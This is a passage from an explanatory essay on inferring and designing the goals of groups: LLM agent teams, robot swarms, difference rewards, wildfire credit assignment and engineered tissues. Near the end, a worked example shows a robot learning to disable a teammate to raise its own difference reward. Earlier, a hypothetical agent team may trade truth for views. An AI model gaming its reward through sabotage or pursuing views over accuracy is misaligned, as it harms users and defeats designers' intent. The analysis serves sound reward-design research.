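I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If all ten agents swing together between high and low guesses, the current error perfectly predicts whether the next one will be high or low, which is worth 1 bit. Each agent's guess predicts this equally well, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. In a simpler case, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a group signal records whether they chose the same. If matches and mismatches alternate, the signal perfectly predicts its next value, but neither agent's choice alone predicts it, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive score means that the group as a whole carries information that its members don't carry separately. A negative score doesn't rule this out, because information duplicated across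 agents also lowers the score.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a significantly high score at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. The pooled results, however, were highly significant with every prompt, and the typical score was above zero after corrections for small samples and trends over time. The method can therefore show that groups of a certain kind tend to be integrated, but here it provided little evidence about any one group.

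The prompts changed how the agents worked together. Agents with personas took on more distinct roles than agents given only the rules, and agents told to think about others took on the most distinct roles. Another test measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. After the same corrections, the guesses predicted the error only when agents were told to think about others, and even then the best two guesses predicted it about as well as all three.

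The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups did better when they had more of both shared information and information that appeared only in combination, but neither predicted success by itself. Riedl suggests that a group needs common aims as well as complementary roles. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between high and low.

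A high score doesn't show which goal a group is pursuing, since a team could coordinate just as closely to spread false articles as to remove them. Riedl points out that even very simple systems can be integrated in this sense. The causal criterion for collective agency also requires a goal that predicts how the group would respond to changes.

### Whether the group could have done better

A team that recommends false articles may be trying to get views, or it may be unable to recognise them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate such cases by comparing a system's performance with what its capabilities allow:

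goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its capabilities allow − random score)

A system that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task imperfectly. One that does only as well as random choice scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

The researchers estimated capabilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to find the two tallest blocks using inaccurate measurements and stack them. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most models scored below 1. Encouraging one model to "really go for it" helped but did not bring it up to its full ability. The study tested eight models in March and April 2025, each working alone.

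Applying the definition to a group means deciding whether the ability to coordinate counts as one of its capabilities. Suppose a team must recommend 50 true articles from a large pool that is half false. Choosing at random would give 25 true articles on average. Separate tests of the agents that detect falsehoods and rank articles suggest that the team could reach 45, but it averages only 35. Its goal-directedness is

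(35 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 0.5

Now suppose the engineer also gives the team an instruction that costs it nothing to follow, such as to include no more than five articles about sport, when sport is no more popular than anything else. The instruction reaches the agent that makes the final list only half the time. If the instruction to avoid falsehoods gets lost equally often, and the team then chooses without regard to truth, the best average it can achieve is halfway between 45 and 25, which is 35. Its goal-directedness becomes

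(35 − 25) / (35 − 25) = 1

The team does worse than its members' abilities would allow, but as well as its communication allows. An engineer who calculates both figures can see that the problem is in how instructions reach the members. If the sport instruction had always arrived, poor communication would be a less likely explanation, and the engineer would have more reason to suspect that the team was giving up truth for views.

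### A different goal or a failure to coordinate

Failing to coordinate can also give a group a new goal. If a manager dividing the work regularly fails to pass on the limit on false articles but does pass on the target for views, the team will tend to maximise views and will probably keep doing so on new data. Maximising views is then its goal in the predictive sense, even though nobody decided to drop the limit.

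The news team with the contradictory documentation probably made a mistake rather than pursuing views. Its ranking formula contains no term for views. The formula would make sense for a list of suspicious articles that moderators should check first, and it attracted views because false articles happened to be popular.

The consultancy provides better evidence of a goal, because when some members refused to help, the others worked around them and still produced a proposal. However, this could also happen if agents just stopped emailing colleagues who sent nothing useful. Having different members refuse in different runs would show how much obstruction the consultancy can overcome.

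In the news task, making true articles more popular than false ones would help to distinguish the explanations, as would repeating the limit on false articles in every agent's assignment.

| Explanation | If true articles become more popular | If every assignment repeats the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the limit but puts views first | It recommends mostly true articles | It still recommends many false articles |
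| The limit gets lost and the team seeks views | It recommends mostly true articles | It recommends far fewer false articles |
| The team ranks false articles highest by mistake | It still recommends mostly false articles | It still recommends mostly false articles, unless an agent notices the mistake |

The team has to build a new program after each change. Running the old code on new data would test only the code, which would keep putting false articles first whatever the team's goal was. The engineer also needs many runs of each version, because runs can fail for different reasons. Repeating the limit would be enough to correct a team that had lost it, but a team that put views first would need a different incentive.

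## Designing the parts so that the whole serves a chosen goal

An engineer who knows why a team of agents ignores an instruction still has to decide what to change. Designing a group is the reverse of inferring its goal. The designer starts with a goal for the group and looks for rewards, rules and connections that will lead the members to achieve it.

For some goals, a simple rule is enough. *Collective intelligence as a public good* (Leonard and Levin, 2022) describes a rule for spreading robots over an area they have to monitor. Each robot finds the part of the area that is closer to it than to any other robot, and moves to the centre of that part. Suppose two robots stand 1 and 3 metres from the left end of a 12-metre corridor. The first is already at the centre of its part, which runs from 0 to 2 metres, but the second moves to 7 metres. The border between their parts is now at 4 metres,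 so they move to 2 and 8, and they gradually settle at 3 and 9. The average distance from a point in the corridor to the nearest robot falls from 3.5 metres to 1.5, the lowest possible, even though each robot needs only its neighbour's position.

How the parts are connected also matters. If only one robot can carry a sensor, its place in the communication network affects how accurately the group learns what the sensor detects. A voting rule can also help. In the pollution simulation, for example, median voting helped by giving each country a fairly stable goal.

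For harder goals, designers often don't know a good rule, so they give the members rewards and let them learn. But Leonard and Levin warn that when the members' interests conflict with the group's, the only reachable equilibria may be worse for everyone than the best arrangement.

### Using an inferred goal to change a group

If the group already exists, it helps to know what goal it currently pursues. Suppose the town council wants its grant committee to fund more projects for poor families. The committee's inferred goal is households reached minus cost in thousands of pounds. This gives poverty no weight, so more accurate cost estimates would not particularly help the poor. But the committee values saving £1,000 as much as reaching one more household, so the council could pay £20,000 towards any project for poor families, which would improve the project's chances as much as reaching 20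 more households.

Suppose a breakfast club for poor families would reach 60 households for £40,000, and a skate park would reach 70 for £35,000. Without the subsidy, the skate park wins by 35 points to 20. With it, the breakfast club costs the committee only £20,000 and scores 40. The breakfast club then wins with the votes of the second and third members, even though the council hasn't replaced anyone or changed anyone's mind.

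The council can also use the inferred goal to check its work. Projects for poor families that would have lost by fewer than 20 points should now win, and those that would have lost by more should still lose. If projects in the second group start winning too, the members may be trying to please the council, and the council will need a new model of the committee.

With AI agents, the engineer also has to check that a change didn't improve the group's performance only by making it use more computing power. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the group's performance by the best that a single agent can do with the same budget. Suppose a change raises a team's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent but doubles the amount of text it generates. If a single agent that generates as much text also succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1, and working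 together has added nothing. The ratio's usefulness also depends on how performance is measured. If the engineer counted only views, a news team would score well even if it gained them by recommending false articles.

### Paying each member for the difference it makes

In the 1990s David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a general theory of how to choose members' rewards. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call the goal for the whole group the world utility, G, and each member's own goal its private utility. Good private utilities have two properties:

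- They are factored. If one member changes its behaviour and the others don't, its private utility rises only if G rises, so a member's gain never lowers G.
- They are learnable. A member's private utility depends much more on what that member does than on what the others do, so it can detect the effect of its own actions.

The difference reward is a private utility with both properties:

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

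Suppose three robots can cover three sites, and G is the number of sites covered. Robot i's reward, D_i, is G minus the value G would have without that robot. Two robots are at site A, one is at B and none is at C, so G is 2. Each robot at A gets a reward of 2 − 2 = 0, because A would still be covered without it. If one of them moves to C, G rises to 3 and that robot gets 3 − 2 = 1. The reward is factored because the second term doesn't depend on what robot i does, so if the other robots stay where they are, any change in D_i equals the change in G.

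Rewards are also factored if every robot's reward is G, but they are harder to learn from. Suppose one robot moves from A to C while the robot at B moves to A. G is 2 before and after, so it doesn't show that the first robot's move helped. The first robot's difference reward rises from 0 to 1, while the other robot's falls from 1 to 0.

A reward that splits the credit among the robots at a site is easier to learn from but isn't factored. Suppose covering A is worth 10 points, covering C is worth 3, and two robots are at A. Each gets 5 points there and would get only 3 at C, so both stay, even though moving one of them to C would add 3 points to G. With the difference reward, a robot earns 0 by staying and 3 by moving.

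Designers usually can't make both properties perfect. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a factored collective generally can't also give each member a reward that depends only on that member's own move. With the three robots, for example, going to C helps only if no other robot is there, so a reward that tracks G has to depend on the other robots' moves too.

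### A bar that is better with fewer people

Wolpert and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of a well-known puzzle about a crowded bar. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents chose one of seven nights to go out. A night with x agents added x × e^(−x/6) to G, an amount that is highest when x is 6. The best arrangement has six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The table shows a typical result after 2,000 weeks.

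| Each agent's reward | World reward per week | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Six on each of six nights, 132 on the other |
| G itself | 6.01 | Between the two extremes |
| Equal share of its night's score | 3.25 | Spread evenly, about 24 a night |

The formula explains the gap between the top and bottom rows. An agent's share of the score on the crowded night is almost zero. It would get a share of 0.31 by joining six others on a quiet night, so it moves, and so does everyone else until all the nights are too full. But a seventh guest lowers a quiet night's score from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for joining is −0.03. An agent given that reward does better to stay on the crowded night, where its reward is about zero.

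Agents rewarded with G also reached the best arrangement eventually, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. The advantage of the difference reward in the bar example therefore depends on how long the agents have had to learn. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) reports that rewards designed with this theory have produced values of G up to orders of magnitude higher than a shared reward did.

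### Replaying a forest fire

To calculate a difference reward, the designer has to know what would have happened without the member. In the bar this takes one subtraction, but it is harder for a forest fire, which spreads partly by chance. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator that can return to any moment of a fire and replay it with the same random events. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) learn to contain the fire. After each step, the simulator replays the step without one agent's firefighting and credits that agent with the burning it prevented. When each replay used new random events instead, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger.

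Moghaddasi trained the agents eight times with each of four rewards and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score measures how long the cells of the map burned, so lower is better.

| Reward | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team's result, shared by all | 26.6% |
| Cells treated in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replays | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

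The difference reward beat each of the other rewards in all eight pairs of runs that started from the same random seed. It also beat the shared reward and the reward for treated cells after Moghaddasi changed two rules of the simulation, so its advantage is less likely to depend on a quirk of the simulator.

The last row matters because engineers often cannot run replays and instead train a network to estimate each agent's contribution. In four of the runs, Moghaddasi compared the networks' estimates with replays of every action the agents could have taken. The networks predicted the team's overall result very well, but their estimates of how much individual actions contributed were 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The training data include what followed the action an agent took, but not what would have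 followed the other 19. Chance events can also affect the team's result far more than any one agent does, so a network can predict the result well even if it estimates each agent's contribution poorly.

Half of the eight policies trained on estimated credit stopped changing, which complicates the comparison. However, when Moghaddasi removed the limit that caused this, the score was 27.3 per cent, still slightly worse than with a shared reward. The replayed reward is also flawed because it covers only one step, so a crew that clears a firebreak gets no credit for flames that the firebreak stops later.

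### When one member's absence is uninformative

Difference rewards measure the effect of one member at a time, so they can fail when only a joint move helps. Suppose it takes two robots to lift a beam and both are elsewhere. A robot that goes to the beam alone adds nothing and earns a reward of 0, so it never learns to go. Moghaddasi describes a remedy called D++, which calculates what would happen if there were extra copies of the robot. With one extra copy, the beam would rise, so the robot gets credit for going there.

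Two robots can also respond to the same signal at once. If both robots at site A move to C together, A is empty and each robot earns 0 again.

When one member is removed from a group of language models, the others may react to its absence. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) studies a team in which regional agents pass their findings to a writing agent, which produces the final report. Removing one agent's findings and regenerating the report measures that agent's contribution, but the result also depends on how well the writing agent handles incomplete findings, which it didn't encounter in training. A good writing agent could make a useful regional agent look superfluous. Regenerating long texts for every agent also takes a lot of compute. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a method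 that needs less compute because it often reuses text the agents have already generated, and that still lets engineers detect agents that leave the work to others.

### Showing a swarm the result

All these rewards require a formula for G, which can be harder to write than the desired result is to show. Swarm inverse reinforcement learning could recover a reward from recordings, but only if a swarm already behaved as desired. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) instead asked users to show where the robots should end up. Their method, Demo-Cho, uses five such arrangements to work out both a reward and a controller, the program that every robot runs.

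Demo-Cho describes an arrangement by how close each robot is to its nearest neighbour and to each black or white area on the floor:

closeness = 10^(−2 × distance / diameter of the arena)

This number is 1 at the landmark and 0.1 at a distance of half the arena's diameter. The program searches for weights on these numbers that score the user's arrangements above those produced by the controllers it has built so far. It then uses Chocolate, a program that builds controllers from ready-made behaviours and rules for switching between them, to make a new controller that scores well with these weights. It simulates the new controller, adds the result to the comparison and repeats the process 50 times.

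Gharbi and colleagues used 20 small wheeled robots and four missions:

- Homing: gather on a black circle by the end of three minutes.
- Aggregation: gather on a black circle as quickly as possible, with a white circle and a light to help the robots find their way.
- Shelter: gather quickly in a small shelter that is open on one side.
- Coverage: spread through the arena while avoiding three black areas.

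The researchers compared Demo-Cho with Chocolate alone and with EvoStick, which evolves a neural network. They gave the other two methods the true formula for success. For each mission, they built ten controllers with each method and tried each controller once in simulation and once on real robots. In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well as the other two on all four missions. All three did worse on real robots, but Demo-Cho still matched Chocolate, and both beat EvoStick at aggregation. Demo-Cho saves the user from writing a formula, but it used fifty times as many simulations.

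Later work extends the idea to longer tasks and to movement. *Automatic design of robot swarms that perform composite missions* (Szpirer, Garzón Ramos and Birattari, 2024) describes swarms built to carry out one demonstrated mission after another. In one sequence, the demonstrations showed robots gathered at the centre of a white circle, but the finished swarm stayed near the circle's edge. It copied the demonstrations less exactly but was better prepared for the next mission, because robots near the edge could see the walls better and respond quickly to the cue. Under another version of the method, the robots got trapped in the circle because they couldn't perceive the walls.

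Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, let people steer three simulated robots with commands such as "stop" and "come here". One neural network learned to tell the human demonstrations from the robots' own behaviour, while the robots' policy earned rewards for fooling it. The network saw only measures of the whole swarm, such as its average speed and how closely it was grouped. This worked well when the robots had to stand still or move at full speed. Three results show where it went wrong:

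- When the task was to gather, the policies trained on human demonstrations mostly stood still. The human operators had gathered the robots quickly and left them standing for most of the 51 seconds, so stillness dominated the examples.
- When the task was to drive at a steady 10 centimetres a second, the robots kept stopping and starting.
- When the task was to carry virtual items between two areas, the robots moved quickly but at random and delivered items only by accident.

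The behaviours for the first five missions, all except carrying items, remained mostly recognisable on real robots. But this method doesn't produce an explicit reward function, so an engineer must infer the swarm's learned goal from its behaviour, whereas with Demo-Cho the engineer can read the weights.

### Giving living tissue a new target

Engineers who build with living cells could also specify a result and leave the details to the cells, as Jamie Davies and Michael Levin proposed in 2023. According to SynBioBeta's *A Different Biology*, they suggested that designers should engineer genes and proteins but also work with "agential materials", which have goals and problem-solving abilities of their own. In the talk *engineering with agential materials from evolution to biological robotics via bioelectricity*, on Thoughtforms Life, Levin contrasts this approach with a 3D printer that puts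 every cell in place. He imagines a device that would communicate a target shape to the cells, which would then build it.

Some of the evidence comes from xenobots, small moving bodies that researchers make from frog cells. *Biological Robots* describes how engineers bring cells together and influence the size and composition of the group, after which the cells form a moving body by themselves. Xenobots can then gather loose cells into groups that become new xenobots. In GESDA's *Xenobots and computer-designed organisms*, their makers say they needed neither genetic engineering nor a full understanding of the cells' internal workings. In 2023 Gizem Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues reported that adult human cells can also build themselves into moving bodies.

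These results show that engineers can save much work by using what cells already do. They are weaker evidence that cells pursue a target that engineers can change. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* reports a common opposing assumption, that cells and tissues are complicated physical and chemical machines with little agency. Such machines can also assemble themselves. For example, mixed cells that stick to each other with different strengths will sort themselves into groups, and engineers can predict some of the resulting arrangements from adhesion alone.

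The two-headed planarians come closer than the xenobots to showing a changed target, but in neither case did tissue build a new shape that an engineer had chosen freely. A good test would be to give the same signal to cells in several different starting arrangements. If the cells reached the chosen shape each time, the engineer wouldn't have to plan a separate route for each arrangement. But if every arrangement needed its own treatment, describing the tissue as having a target would add little to a chemical explanation.

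### When the goal is wrong or the members adapt

A wrongly inferred goal can do more harm in design than in prediction, because a new design can change the conditions under which the goal fitted. Demo-Cho's coverage mission shows how this could happen. The robots were supposed to avoid the three black areas, yet the inferred weights rewarded having a robot near each of them. The controllers still performed well, perhaps because a swarm that spreads across this arena always has some robots near each area. If an engineer reused the weights in an arena with all three areas in one corner, the weights could draw robots towards that corner, which would be a serious mistake if the black areas marked holes in the floor. Gharbi and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the weights, and moving the black areas in simulation would be an easy way to test how much it matters.

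Even with the right goal, the members may earn their new rewards in ways the designer didn't expect. In the earlier example of two robots at site A and one at B, suppose that a second robot at a site adds 0.2 points because two robots miss less than one does. G is then 2.2, and each robot at A earns 2.2 − 2 = 0.2. If one of them learns to disable the other, G falls to 2, but the reward of the one still working at A rises to 2 − 1 = 1 because it alone now covers the site.

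The difference reward fails here because the robot can change the second term, the value of G without the robot. The general version of Wolpert and colleagues' theory avoids this by removing everything that the member affects, which here means both robots at A. The reward is then 2.2 − 1 = 1.2 before the sabotage and 2 − 1 = 1 after it, so sabotage now lowers the robot's reward. But the designer has to know in advance what each member can affect, which is difficult if the members keep learning new actions.

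Members may also have wishes that the designer can't replace. The simulated agents in the bar acted only on their assigned reward function, but people would not keep turning up with 131 others on the worst night of the week just because it was good for the total.

Adaptation also affects when an engineer should check a design. In the bar, the world reward under equal shares got worse as the agents learned, so an early check would have made that design look better than it was. The town council should likewise review its grants again a year after introducing the subsidy. By then, applicants will have noticed that a project for poor families costs the committee £20,000 less, and some may say their skate parks are for poor families.
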